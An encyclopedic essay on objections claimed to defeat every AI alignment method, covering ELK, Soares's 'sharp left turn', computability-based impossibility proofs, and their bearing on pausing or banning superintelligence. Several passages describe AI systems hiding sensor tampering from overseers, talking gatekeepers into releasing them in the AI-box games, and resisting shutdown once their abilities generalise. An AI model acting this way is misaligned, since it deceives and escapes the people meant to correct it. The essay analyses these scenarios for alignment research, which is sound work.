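# Objections to every alignment method as a reason to pause or never build superintelligence

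## What makes an objection to alignment universal

Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses humans at every important kind of thinking. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers intend, or at least nothing disastrous to people. Researchers have proposed many alignment methods, including training a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, training it to tell the truth, studying its internal workings for signs of trouble, and having other AI systems monitor it. Most objections to these methods are local, meaning that they apply to only one method, but a few seem to apply to any method anyone might try. Some researchers and organisations have concluded from these few that nobody should build superintelligence until the objections are answered, and others that nobody should ever build it.

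A universal objection, if sound, counts against every alignment method in a stated class. The class must be stated because few objections apply to every method. For example, mistakes by human raters are a problem for all methods that learn from human ratings, but no others.

### Looking for the case in which a method fails

Engineers mostly find out whether a design works by building it. But a bad enough failure with superintelligence would leave nobody able to try again, so a good deal of alignment research happens on paper. One person proposes a method and another looks for a situation in which it would go wrong.

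The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, makes this an explicit game in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). A "builder" proposes a strategy for training an AI, and a "breaker" tries to construct a counterexample, a case where the strategy works poorly. In the toy scenario, an AI predicts what will follow from a plan, including what the sensors will show. If the plan involves tampering with the sensors, the predicted future can look good on screen even though it is bad. The AI may have the information that the sensor readings are false, and "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK) is the problem of getting that information out of it.

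Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains why the builder's obvious first move, asking the AI many questions to which people know the answers and rewarding correct replies, falls short. This training could produce a system that tells the truth, or one that works out what the questioner believes and repeats it. If the answer key contains no mistakes, the two systems give identical replies, so the training gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. Their answers differ only on questions that people would get wrong, such as whether someone has tampered with a convincing camera feed.

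The breaker's cases can be far-fetched. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, its 2022 public call for new ideas, ARC acknowledged that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". It wanted a strategy for which it could think of no counterexample, a much higher bar than usually working. Losing a round of the game is therefore weak evidence that a method would fail in use. The breaker must still name a specific case. The objection that "something will happen that you did not foresee" applies to every bridge and every vaccine, so a breaker allowed to use it would win every round without anybody learning anything.

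ARC also reported that, for every training strategy it had thought of so far, it could describe a case in which the trained model gives plainly bad answers even though it has the information to give better ones. This is close to a universal objection, but weaker. Let F(m, c) mean "method m fails in case c". A breaker who has won every round has shown that for each m there is some c with F(m, c), and the c may be different each time. Someone with a universal objection claims that a single c, or a single recipe for producing one, works against every m in the class. That claim is also easier to refute, because one good answer to the recipe would remove the objection to the whole class.

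The main candidates for such a recipe are these:

- A smarter agent is unpredictable: anyone who could foresee its every move would have to be as capable as it is, so designers cannot check its plans in advance.
- A proxy breaks under strong optimisation: whatever measurable stand-in designers choose for what they want, a powerful enough system will find ways of raising the measure that they never wanted.
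- Overseers are open to persuasion: a system that understands people well enough can talk them out of using the off switch.
- Capabilities generalise further than alignment: when a system's abilities start to carry over to situations unlike its training, its good behaviour does not carry over with them.
- There is only one critical try: the first time anyone runs an AI able to overpower humanity, a failure will leave nobody able to correct it.

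### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People can mean different things by a universal objection. Let M be the set of all possible methods in the class, and K(t) the set of methods that researchers have found by date t. Let T be the date when somebody builds superintelligence if work continues at its present pace. Let S(m) mean that method m survives the objection.

| Claim | In words | In symbols |
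|---|---|---|
| Known-method claim | No alignment method proposed so far survives the objection | For every m in K(now), not S(m) |
| In-time claim | No method that survives will be found before superintelligence is built at the present pace | For every m in K(T), not S(m) |
| Impossibility claim | No method that survives can exist | For every m in M, not S(m) |

Since K(now) is part of K(T), and K(T) is part of M, the impossibility claim entails the in-time claim, and the in-time claim entails the known-method claim. Neither entailment holds in reverse, and the history of cryptography provides a counterexample to both reversals. In 1970 every cipher in the open literature required two correspondents to share a secret key beforehand. No published method worked for strangers whose only line was open to an eavesdropper, and there seemed to be a good reason why none could, since the eavesdropper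 would hear everything the strangers told each other. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that lets the strangers agree on a secret key even while the eavesdropper listens.

In 1970, the known-method claim was true of the strangers' problem. The in-time claim would have been false if they had needed an answer by 1980, but true if they had needed it by 1975. The impossibility claim was false in either case.

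Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Anyone can check the known-method claim by going through the proposals, which is tedious but finite. ARC's report on its training strategies is a claim of this kind, and the words "so far" limit it to known strategies. The in-time claim is a forecast of how fast alignment research and AI development will move. It can change from true to false without any new idea, simply because T moves later. The impossibility claim needs an argument that covers methods nobody has imagined yet, so a list of failures is not enough, however long it is.

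### One objection put to many plans

In 2022, Nate Soares made the fullest attempt to apply a single objection across the alignment field. He was then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment since before the field had that name. He published two connected essays, one stating the objection and the other applying it to the research plans of the time.

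Soares expects that some team will eventually train an AI whose abilities carry over to fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, well enough to threaten the whole world. He calls this moment the "sharp left turn". To illustrate it, he imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains its systems in video games and simulations. The systems learn to pursue goals that their operators describe in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and to give correct answers to moral questions. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. It thinks as accurately as before in the new domains, but its training to accept shutdown no longer works.

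His reason is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to reason well, because those lessons rest on a simple common structure, much as all sorts of facts about sharing out apples rest on arithmetic. Training therefore pushes a system strongly towards competence. But competence can serve many different goals, and nothing pushes the system comparably hard towards the one its designers intended. A competent system with almost any goal also has a reason to avoid shutdown, and that reason works directly against the training.

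Soares's evidence is mainly one historical case. Natural selection shaped apes for reproductive fitness alone, but when their descendants became able to reason about fitness, they did not adopt it as a goal, and they invented condoms. Soares lists the usual replies (natural selection did not optimise very intelligently, and human trainers can foresee the problem and adjust) but does not pursue them, saying he is summarising his position rather than arguing for it. So in his second essay he tests plans against an objection that he assumes is sound.

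The second essay, Soares's *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), is the survey itself, written mostly as short dialogues with imagined versions of other researchers. The first plan is to build a generally truthful AI, so that its operators could ask whether it was plotting to deceive them and how to fix that. Soares asks how they would make the system truthful in the first place, and how it would stay truthful after the turn. He compares this with an easier task, building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is just carbon atoms in a regular lattice, yet he thinks nobody has any idea how to keep a highly capable system aimed even at that. Truth is a harder target, because defining it requires settling what is in the operators' minds, which omissions are honest, and which ways of translating an alien concept into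 a human one count as manipulation. Unless truthfulness is for some reason more likely than other goals to last through the turn, the plan assumes a solution to the problem it is supposed to help with.

With ELK, the same question takes two steps. Soares imagines training a second system alongside the main one to report what the main system knows and raise the alarm when the main system starts to contemplate deception. A third system then uses those reports to expose the bad behaviour to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network in small steps during training. Soares worries first that the sudden gain in ability may not come from gradient descent, much as humanity's technology accumulated in its culture rather than its genes, in which case further training may not correct it quickly. His second worry is that the main system's concepts may become unreadable to the reporter.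 He compares the reporter to a scientist who has scanned mammal brains throughout evolution and can decode the visual cortex well, but then encounters a species that starts doing abstract mathematics. If the reporter does keep pace, it has presumably taken the sharp left turn itself, and its designers face the same problem as with truthful AI, which is how to keep it reporting honestly through that turn.

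ELK is the clearest example of why the objection looks universal. The objection does not depend on a flaw specific to ELK, and if a component is added, the same question applies to that component.

Soares is more favorable to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, and supports more of it. He thinks it would solve the hard problem only if the tools still work on fairly difficult concepts after the turn, the system's architecture happens to be easy to aim at a concept the designers choose, and the tools give an understanding deep enough to do the aiming. He doubts each of these, and expects interpretability mostly to help some other plan that does not exist yet.

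Soares praises only one of the plans he discusses at length, John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. Wentworth conjectures that concepts have a common format, determined by the mathematics of the world rather than by the mind that holds them. Someone who understood that format could perhaps read an AI's concepts and pick out the ones it ought to pursue. Soares thinks the key hypothesis is wrong and expects the research to fail. He still counts it as an attack on the problem because it is aimed at a mind that has already gone through the turn, and it tries to identify that mind's concepts in a way that stays valid as its picture of the world changes. That would be a first step towards directing the mind at a particular concept. Soares asks whether a plan would answer the objection if its research achieved everything hoped for. In his view, natural abstractions passes this test, but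 truthful AI fails because a truthful system is the hoped-for result, and the research doesn't include a way to get one.

At the end, he counts about three MIRI-supported approaches that tackle some part of the hard problem. One other, natural abstractions, might help if it succeeded wildly, and so might interpretability if it were ambitious enough. About two more might add a little safety if someone else solved the core difficulty. Nine or more either assume the difficulty away or are meant to avoid it.

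Soares's survey is one researcher's judgment of about fifteen approaches. He warns that he is probably misunderstanding several of them, and he showed only a few of the dialogues to the people concerned. A researcher who co-wrote the truthful-AI proposal replied in the comments that it was never meant to solve the hard part, but to leave society better placed to tackle such problems and to draw in people whose work might later overlap with alignment. Another commenter complained that the survey omitted an agent he had designed, which he could prove would not try to kill everyone if one parameter were set high enough. He conceded that the design was intractable in its current form and relied on a strong assumption about what the agent can represent. His complaint is logically fair whether or not his proof holds up against the sharp left turn, because the known-method claim covers every proposed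 method, and a survey supports it only as far as the survey is complete.

Soares does not claim that alignment is impossible. He says it is a misconception that he thinks alignment is extraordinarily difficult. He describes it as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, made trickier because people will probably have to master general intelligence before they have spent much time working with it. He is pessimistic because, as he sees it, almost nobody is working on the hard parts. Only a handful of people were pursuing the MIRI-style research directions, which he would expect to take about a century at the pace of the previous decade. He writes that he would start to think the odds might be favourable if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated agendas.

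### Two senses of "impossible"

The word "impossible" tends to blur these claims together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that became MIRI, separated two uses of it in *On Doing the Impossible* (2008). It can mean that there is a mathematical proof of impossibility from specified axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that." His example of a provable impossibility is a perpetual motion machine made of gears. People understand gears well enough to show that no arrangement of them obeying known physics will run for ever. When people don't understand a domain, they find no solution whether or not one exists. He admitted that all his own past uses of the word had been of the second kind.

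In that second use, calling alignment impossible is a known-method claim that covers only the methods one person has thought of.

Yudkowsky's favourite demonstration was the AI-box experiment, a game he recounts in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). He played an AI confined to a computer, and another person, with money at stake, played a gatekeeper who could win by refusing to let the AI out for the length of the conversation. Onlookers could not imagine what would make a gatekeeper give in, but he won the first three games before losing the last two. He concluded that an argument that would persuade someone may exist even if they can't think of it. The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge how he won, and five games against acquaintances are a small sample. Still, the games lend some support to the worry that overseers can be persuaded, and they are also a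 reason to doubt any universal objection that concludes something can't happen because nobody can see how it could.

In the same essay Yudkowsky announced that building a "Friendly AI", his term then for an aligned one, was impossible, and told his readers not to panic. He meant it in the weaker sense. Fourteen years later he published a long list of lethalities, reasons why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote in its preamble that none of the difficulties on the list is impossible in principle, or even beyond human science given a hundred years and unlimited retries, though many readers took the list for a proof of doom. He imagined a textbook from a century in the future with all the simple ideas that turn out to work, and thought people with that book could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He claimed that humanity was not on course to find those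 ideas in time and get them right on the first critical try. This is the in-time claim, and he explicitly denied the impossibility claim.

The preamble also sets a low standard for success. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that did some decisive piece of work with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Soares adopts the same threshold and calls the search for provable guarantees silly. Without a threshold, S(m) has no fixed meaning. An objector who demands certainty can easily rule out every method while showing little about whether any of them would work well enough. Other authors offer proofs of impossibility, some based on results about what computers can compute, and the standard of success they set is one of the things to check.

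### When an objection proves too much

An argument that defeats every alignment method may defeat other things as well. An argument proves too much if its reasoning would also establish something known to be false. Scott Alexander's *Proving Too Much* (2013) gives the example of someone who says that you cannot be an atheist because it is impossible to disprove the existence of God. By the same reasoning, you cannot disbelieve in Bigfoot, since nobody can disprove his existence either. People may reasonably disbelieve in Bigfoot, so something is wrong with the argument.

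Mizrahi's *On Proving Too Much*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Acta Analytica*, distinguishes three things a critic might mean by saying that an argument proves too much. The critic may grant that the argument is valid and conclude that a premise is false. In the Bigfoot case, the false premise is the unspoken one that people may disbelieve only what they can disprove. Or the critic may grant the premises and conclude that the reasoning is invalid. Most mildly, the critic may mean that the argument gives its conclusion some support but does not settle it. None of these criticisms shows that the conclusion is false, so God may exist even though the argument about atheists is a bad one.

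The lack of a known method does not show that no method can exist. In 1970, nobody had found a way for strangers to agree on a secret over an open line, but cryptographers later found one. People risk a similar mistake when they state some universal objections loosely. For example, nobody can predict a much stronger chess player's moves, but an observer can predict that the player will follow the rules and very probably win. An objector who argues from the unpredictability of smarter agents therefore has to say which facts about an agent cannot be predicted, and why its goals are among them.

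The charge can also fail, because it works only if the parallel argument has the same form. A critic might say that nobody proves a bridge safe against every contingency, yet people cross bridges. The objector can reply that engineers learned to build bridges partly from ones that collapsed, and that nobody will learn from a failed superintelligence in that way. Because of that difference, the critic needs a closer parallel than bridges.

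### Three ways to respond

One can reject an objection that seems to defeat every alignment method by finding a false premise, a faulty step, or a true parallel that shows it proves too much. In Soares's survey, an imagined critic modelled loosely on the researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah argues that evolution never tried to align humans with reproductive fitness, so a little cleverness in training might be enough where evolution failed. Soares answers that the hard problem appears by default, and asks whether the critic has any specific ideas for tackling it. That is a fair question for someone who is counting on a clever fix, but someone who denies that a problem exists does not owe a solution to it. The dispute is then about the evidence for the objection, and Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, challenged Yudkowsky's list on its evidence and confidence.

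One can also accept the objection for now and keep looking for a method, as ARC did when it offered prizes for training strategies it could not break. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* recommends keeping the reasons for failure in mind while sincerely intending to succeed because, it argues, someone who can state exactly why a thing is impossible is often close to a solution. A mathematician who takes this approach to an open problem risks only years of work, but the search for an alignment method has a deadline set by whoever is building the most capable systems. Anyone who relies on that search therefore needs some reason to think it will succeed in time.

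The remaining response is not to build superintelligence. A halt is any enforced stop to work towards it, whatever its length. It can be a pause, which is meant to end after a fixed time or once more is known, a conditional ban, which lasts until stated conditions hold, or a permanent ban, which has no provision for ending. A halt's exit condition is what people must show or agree on before it ends. Two proposals for building something else fall between a halt and business as usual. One is a non-agentic system, which answers or predicts but does not pursue goals of its own. The other is bounded capability, a deliberate limit on how able, general or autonomous an AI system may be.

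Whether an objection supports pausing or never building superintelligence depends largely on which claim it establishes. If an alignment method is possible but won't be found in time, a pause is useful because it gives researchers longer to find one. If no method is possible, a temporary pause only postpones the failure.

In 2022 Soares did not expect a halt. He thought the chance of getting the leading AI teams to agree not to race had gone by about late 2015. Worldwide regulation seemed politically out of reach to him, and he doubted that officials could tell a real solution from a bad one. He still endorsed the attempts, and acknowledged that good enough global coordination would be "a win condition".

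## Mathematical impossibility arguments and the case for never building

Yudkowsky and Soares think an alignment method is possible but will probably come too late. A smaller group of writers claim that no method can exist. Most of them argue from theorems about what computers can compute, but one argument is based on evolution.

### Yampolskiy's control problem

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the broadest impossibility argument in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He reduces several dozen definitions of the AI control problem to the question of how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He concludes that it can't, and that no safe design for superintelligence is possible.

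Yampolskiy's test requires people to stay in control, which is more than alignment requires. An AI that ran the world kindly and never did anything disastrous could count as aligned but would fail the test.

Yampolskiy studies only the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself to become more capable, reasoning that anyone who can solve the hardest version can handle the easier ones. A solution to the hardest version would cover the easier ones, but a proof that the hardest version is impossible doesn't show that the easier ones are too. For example, nobody can trisect every angle with ruler and compass, but a right angle can be trisected. Yampolskiy accepts that a program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable, and he leaves the cases in between, which include a superintelligence that doesn't rewrite itself, to future work.

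He also counts only complete safety as success. He says people can hope for safer AI at best, and that where extinction is possible "there is no such thing as partial safety".

Finally, he puts the burden of proof on the optimists. Computer scientists, he says, normally check that a problem is solvable before they work on it, and nobody has published a proof that control is solvable even in principle. It is reasonable to demand that proof from someone about to switch on a superintelligence, but strange to demand it from researchers, since the usual way to prove a problem solvable is to solve it, as Diffie and Hellman did when they showed how strangers could agree on a secret key.

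Yampolskiy's own proof covers four types of control, which he illustrates with a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over when that is safe. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and drives to the gym because it judges that a workout would benefit the passenger. He argues that none of the four guarantees both safety and control.

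Against explicit control, he offers the paradox of an AI given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. This shows that nothing can obey every possible order. But that is equally true of soldiers and sheepdogs, and nobody concludes that they are uncontrollable. An AI that answered "that order makes no sense" would do no harm.

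He argues against delegated control on the grounds that a superintelligent adviser is useful to us only if its values differ from ours, and that we are not safe if they do. But a doctor can want exactly what the patient wants and still be useful, because the doctor knows more.

He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises between these extremes and says they guarantee neither safety nor control. He gives no separate proof for them, though most alignment researchers are trying to achieve aligned control.

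The rest of his case borrows impossibility results from other fields, including control theory, economics and voting theory. Arrow's theorem, for example, shows that no voting rule for ranking three or more options meets a short list of fairness conditions. The theorem is an obstacle to building an AI that combines everybody's preferences perfectly, but much less of an obstacle to building one that doesn't kill everybody, since countries can hold elections without a perfect voting rule. The borrowed result that bears most directly on whether an AI is safe comes from computability theory.

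### From the halting problem to harm

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a predictor existed, somebody could write a program that feeds its own code to the predictor and then does the opposite of what is predicted, looping for ever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs for ever". The prediction would be wrong either way, so no such predictor can exist. This prediction task is called the halting problem, and computer scientists describe it as undecidable.

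Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extend the result to safety by a reduction, which means showing that a solution to the new problem would also solve the old one. Suppose a harm checker could take any program and input and always say correctly whether running them will harm people. Take any program T and input I, where the question is whether T halts on I. Now write a new program, HaltHarm, with two steps:

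1. Run T on I, sealed off from the outside world.
2. When that finishes, do something that harms people.

HaltHarm's first step harms nobody, and its second happens only if T halts on I, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts on I. A harm checker that worked on HaltHarm would therefore determine whether T halts on I. No program can determine this for every T and I, so no harm checker can work for every program.

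Suppose T searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 8 is 3 + 5. It tries 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halts at the first exception. If the harmful step is opening the gates of a dam above a town, the combined program opens them exactly when the conjecture is false. A harm checker that worked on every program would therefore settle the conjecture by checking a dozen lines of code. The blog post *The hard problem of hard alignment* gives a version with a language model, which writes one harmless sentence for each step that T takes and advocates violence if T halts.

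Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalizes the result to every property of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No procedure can decide such a property for all programs. "Never harms humans" and "tells the truth" are both properties of this sort.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend an argument about arbitrary programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program and that its input is as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem, which is to stop a machine when it would cause harm and otherwise let it act.

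Their practical conclusion is much milder than their title. They write that accepting approximate answers, as people do with other undecidable problems, would in the best case leave an "arbitrarily small, yet positive" error rate in judging whether a machine is harmful. That rules out certainty but allows odds far better than the fifty per cent Yudkowsky said he would accept.

### Proving one program safe

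Undecidability means that every checker fails on some program, but someone building an AI needs only one program and a proof that it is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict.

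Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply that we could look only at restricted classes of program. They argue that this won't help, because a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation, and would have to deal with problems as open-ended as epidemics and poverty. But a Turing-complete language can also be used to write predictable programs, such as one that prints a single line.

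Their stronger premise is that the machine must be able to run any program. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. Even a machine that did run arbitrary code could have some provable limits. Engineers have proved that certain operating-system kernels stop one program from interfering with another's memory, whatever those programs are. The reduction itself assumes similar isolation, since T must run without affecting anyone.

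These replies remove the theorem as an obstacle in principle, but they don't show that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe. CSER concedes that complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

Yampolskiy accepts that designers could in theory build a particular AI with the safety properties they want, but argues that in practice they won't. He notes that a top machine-learning conference can draw more than 10,000 people while its safety workshop draws up to 100, and infers that about 1% of researchers are concerned with safety. Even if each of them were ten times as productive as other researchers, the first general AI would have at most about a 9% chance of being designed for safety from the start. Conference attendance is only a rough measure of how many researchers are concerned with safety. More importantly, the calculation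 is about who will build general AI first, so it supports the claim that safety won't be solved in time, not the claim that solving it is impossible.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) try to describe a provable design in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They agree that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. But if engineers start with components proved to have a desired property, and combine them only through operations proved to preserve it, they can build an unlimited number of systems that also have it.

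Their main requirement is that the system always halts. An ordinary feed-forward neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. If its input is L bits long, somebody could in principle check its output for all 2^L possible inputs. This is impossible in practice even for an input of 1,000 bits, a line or two of text, which has about 10^301 possible values.

Melo and colleagues propose a filter. A "judge" function checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a fixed reply that the judge accepts. This guarantees that no rejected output gets through, whatever the network does, but it prevents harm only to the extent that the judge correctly recognises harmful outputs. Melo and colleagues assume this part of alignment is solved, and they call writing such a function the main practical difficulty.

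Running a model in a loop, as agents do, can turn a model that always halts into an agent that never does. A judge that examines one output at a time could also approve every step of a harmful plan. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting the number of steps, or giving the system a goal in which the penalty for continuing eventually exceeds any possible reward. A hard limit works regardless of the system's goal, but the penalty works only if the system pursues the goal its designers wrote, which is part of what alignment is supposed to secure. Melo and colleagues say that halting makes alignment checkable in principle, but doesn't make a system aligned or the check practical.

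### Impossibility theorems of 2025 and 2026

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) answers Melo and colleagues directly with the strongest recent theorem, in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He accepts that somebody could verify a fixed, finite system at one moment, though the check may take impossibly long. But he argues that nobody can ensure that the verification stays valid once the system starts changing itself.

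He assumes that a genuinely general AI is Turing-complete and can modify itself without limit. Let x be the system's current program and Φ(x) the program it turns itself into. He proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether Φ(x) is safe, even given that x is safe. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, here applied to the property of staying safe under modification. A supervising AI doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI and would need its own auditor. Limited testing doesn't solve it either, because for any bounded scheme of checks that never rejects correct evidence, some sequence of modifications passes every check while the system stays unsafe throughout. He concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving, and which is therefore narrow.

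This is a better argument than the one from fixed programs, because a designer's original proof is most likely to stop applying when the system modifies itself. But the theorem is still about the general case of all programs and all ways of changing them. Suppose a system adopts a change only if the change comes with a proof that the new version is safe and will follow the same rule. Checking a finished proof is a mechanical task that always ends. If the proof rules are sound and the first version is safe, every later version will be safe too, even as the system keeps learning. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, such a system could not prove its own proof rules consistent, so people would have to trust them, as mathematicians trust ordinary arithmetic.

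Gumbau Mezquita discusses designs of this sort and argues that they sacrifice something, such as the system's freedom to change in any way. The system would miss some good improvements because it couldn't prove they were safe, but it might still be a superintelligence. A person who refuses experimental brain surgery gives up some possible versions of himself and remains generally intelligent. The result rules out lasting certified safety only for an AI that keeps unlimited freedom to rewrite itself, which people could decline to build.

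*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims five independent impossibilities. One is that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete even when some error is allowed, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Allowing for error makes this more relevant than a result about perfect safety, but it still only covers the worst cases. Checking whether two circuits always give the same output is also coNP-complete, yet chip designers routinely do it for the circuits they build. Another claimed impossibility is based on safe policies having measure zero, so that a policy picked at random would almost certainly be unsafe. Whole numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, but people find them easily because they aren't picking at random.

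*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) makes the most sweeping claim, that no computational approach to AI safety can work. It lists interpretability, AI-assisted alignment research, and debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, among the approaches that fail. It argues that several methods fail because they need a universal approximator, a family of models flexible enough to come close to any function. But a deployed system is only one member of that family, and the fact that the family contains catastrophic members doesn't show that the deployed one is dangerous.

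More modest results can be more useful. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that for any checker there is some truth it can never verify, even when the AI's input has a limited length, and notes that people have similar limits. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) covers only one common arrangement, in which further training never completely removes any output the original model could produce, and a filter with limited computing power checks what goes in and out. System designers can use a result like this because it identifies the arrangement to avoid.

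*Impossibility theorems in AI*, a list of such results, quotes the computer scientist Richard Lipton, who says a proof that no method of type X can solve a problem should lead people to look carefully at methods outside X. He is troubled that authors are often careless about whether X really includes everything.

An impossibility theorem doesn't imply a particular policy either. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) prove that perfect alignment is unattainable for sufficiently general systems. They recommend "managed misalignment", in which many AI agents with different aims keep one another in check. To test the idea, they ran ten ethical debates among language models, with some participants told to argue subversively, and analysed 1,029 comments. Openly available models changed their opinions much more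 often than commercial ones, and the researchers consider this diversity a source of resilience. But the experiment measured changes of opinion in conversation, which gives little reason to think that a large group of misaligned superintelligences would protect anyone.

To support a ban, a theorem would have to show that the risk stays high. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky says that one way to prove impossibility would be to show that an AI cannot modify itself many times while keeping its goals knowably stable and its total probability of failure low. Rice's and Gödel's theorems do not establish how high that probability is. They show that no single method always gets the right answer, which is compatible with a very low failure rate for a well-chosen design.

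### Machines that evolve away from human needs

Remmelt Ellen, an AI-safety organiser, and his mentor Forrest Landry base their argument on an idea they call substrate-needs convergence. The argument is meant to apply even to an AI that starts out with good goals, and it doesn't depend on whether a program's properties can be decided.

The argument concerns machinery that has become self-sufficient, able to mine its own materials and make its own replacement parts. Such a system is a changing population of hardware and code components. Components wear out, new ones replace them, and learning keeps adding new code. Some variants happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help more components like them to exist, so they become more common. This is natural selection, and it can happen without anyone intending it or any component wanting anything.

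Machinery and people need different conditions. Human bodies run on delicate chemical reactions that only work near room temperature. Computer hardware is chemically inert in use and tolerates a much wider range of temperatures and pressures, but making it requires conditions that would kill a person. Ellen and Landry argue that, over time, selection would push conditions on the planet towards what the machines need and out of the range people can live in. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

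An obvious reply is that an aligned superintelligence would see the danger and prevent it. A system clever enough to run a planet could notice that a factory was making the air unbreathable and shut the factory down. It could also design successors with enough error correction that harmful variants almost never arise. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, and errors are independent, keeping three copies and taking a majority vote reduces the chance of a wrong result to about three in a trillion.

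Ellen answers that error correction works for bits because everyone knows what the correct bit is. Nobody has an equally clear definition of an error in a newly learned skill that slightly affects a river a thousand miles away. Monitoring all the effects of one component takes many more components, which have effects of their own. Some harm will also spread before anything detects it. He concludes that there will always be less control than is needed.

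Ellen is right that no system can track all its own side effects, but it may not need to. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable without tracking individual air molecules. Ellen replies that temperature is an easy case and that countless other conditions matter too. That may be true, but the argument then depends on whether harmful side effects build up faster than the system can notice and reverse them. Ellen and Landry assert that selection makes this happen, but they offer no measurement or model to show it.

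Living bodies give mixed evidence. Selection among a person's cells favours those that multiply fastest, and bodies suppress these cells well enough that most people live for decades without dying of cancer. But the suppression eventually fails in many people, and Ellen and Landry's argument requires only one failure on a planetary scale.

Their argument applies only to machinery that no longer needs people. It does not cover a superintelligence that depended on human-run factories, or one that its builders dismantled after fifty years. Maintaining such limits might be politically hopeless, since every company would have reasons to automate the remaining human jobs, but that is a political objection rather than an impossibility argument. Within its scope, their argument supports a permanent ban better than the other impossibility arguments do, because more research would not change what selection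 favours.

### What a counterexample would refute

A single example of a safe mind would refute the claim that none can exist, and Yudkowsky suggested that some people are such examples. In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky points out that calling friendly AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible mind, including human beings, "some of whom are nice and wish they were nicer".

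Kind people are a counterexample to the claim that no general intelligence can care about others. They also weaken arguments that rely only on an AI's ability to run any program. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's observation that a man with paper, a pencil and a rubber is in effect a universal machine. If universality alone made a mind unsafe to live with, people could not safely live with each other.

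The existence of kind people refutes little more than that. No kind person has ever been vastly more capable than everyone else put together, or been able to rewrite his own brain at will. Nobody has designed a kind person either, so the example doesn't show that engineers could make a kind machine. Yampolskiy would also agree that no person is perfectly safe. And kind people need the same air and temperature as everyone else, so the example doesn't answer Ellen and Landry's argument.

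A more abstract argument tries to prove that an aligned superintelligence could exist without describing one. Over any fixed period, a machine with finite sensors can receive only finitely many input sequences, and it has only finitely many possible responses to each. There are therefore finitely many complete policies, each of which somebody could in theory write out as an enormous lookup table. If people could rank the futures these policies would lead to, the finite list would have a best policy, or several tied for best. One of the policies does what a wise and well-meaning group of people would do with the same machine, so the best policy must be at least as good as that one.

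If the counting argument works, it refutes the literal claim that no aligned policy exists. But the best policy might be to do nothing, and a machine that does nothing is hardly a superintelligence. Defenders reply that a very capable mind would be better at holding back, so it could have all the abilities of a superintelligence and rarely use them. That is plausible, but it is an extra premise, because the counting argument alone doesn't show that the best policy belongs to a superintelligent machine.

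The argument also doesn't show how to find the policy. A table covering every input of 1,000 bits would need far more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a builder would need a much shorter description of the policy and would have to recognise the right one. The argument therefore doesn't affect the in-time claim. It also depends on the assumption that the machine affects the world only through the outputs it chooses, whereas Ellen and Landry are concerned with all its other effects, including those of the heat it gives off and the factories it needs.

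### From "not perfectly safe" to "never build"

Even if the theorems establish that nobody can be certain a superintelligence is safe, a permanent ban follows only with the further premise that anything less than certainty is unacceptable where extinction is possible. Yampolskiy supplies this premise when he says that there is no partial safety. Ellen similarly invokes the precautionary principle, saying that if people cannot contain such an AI, they should never come close to building it.

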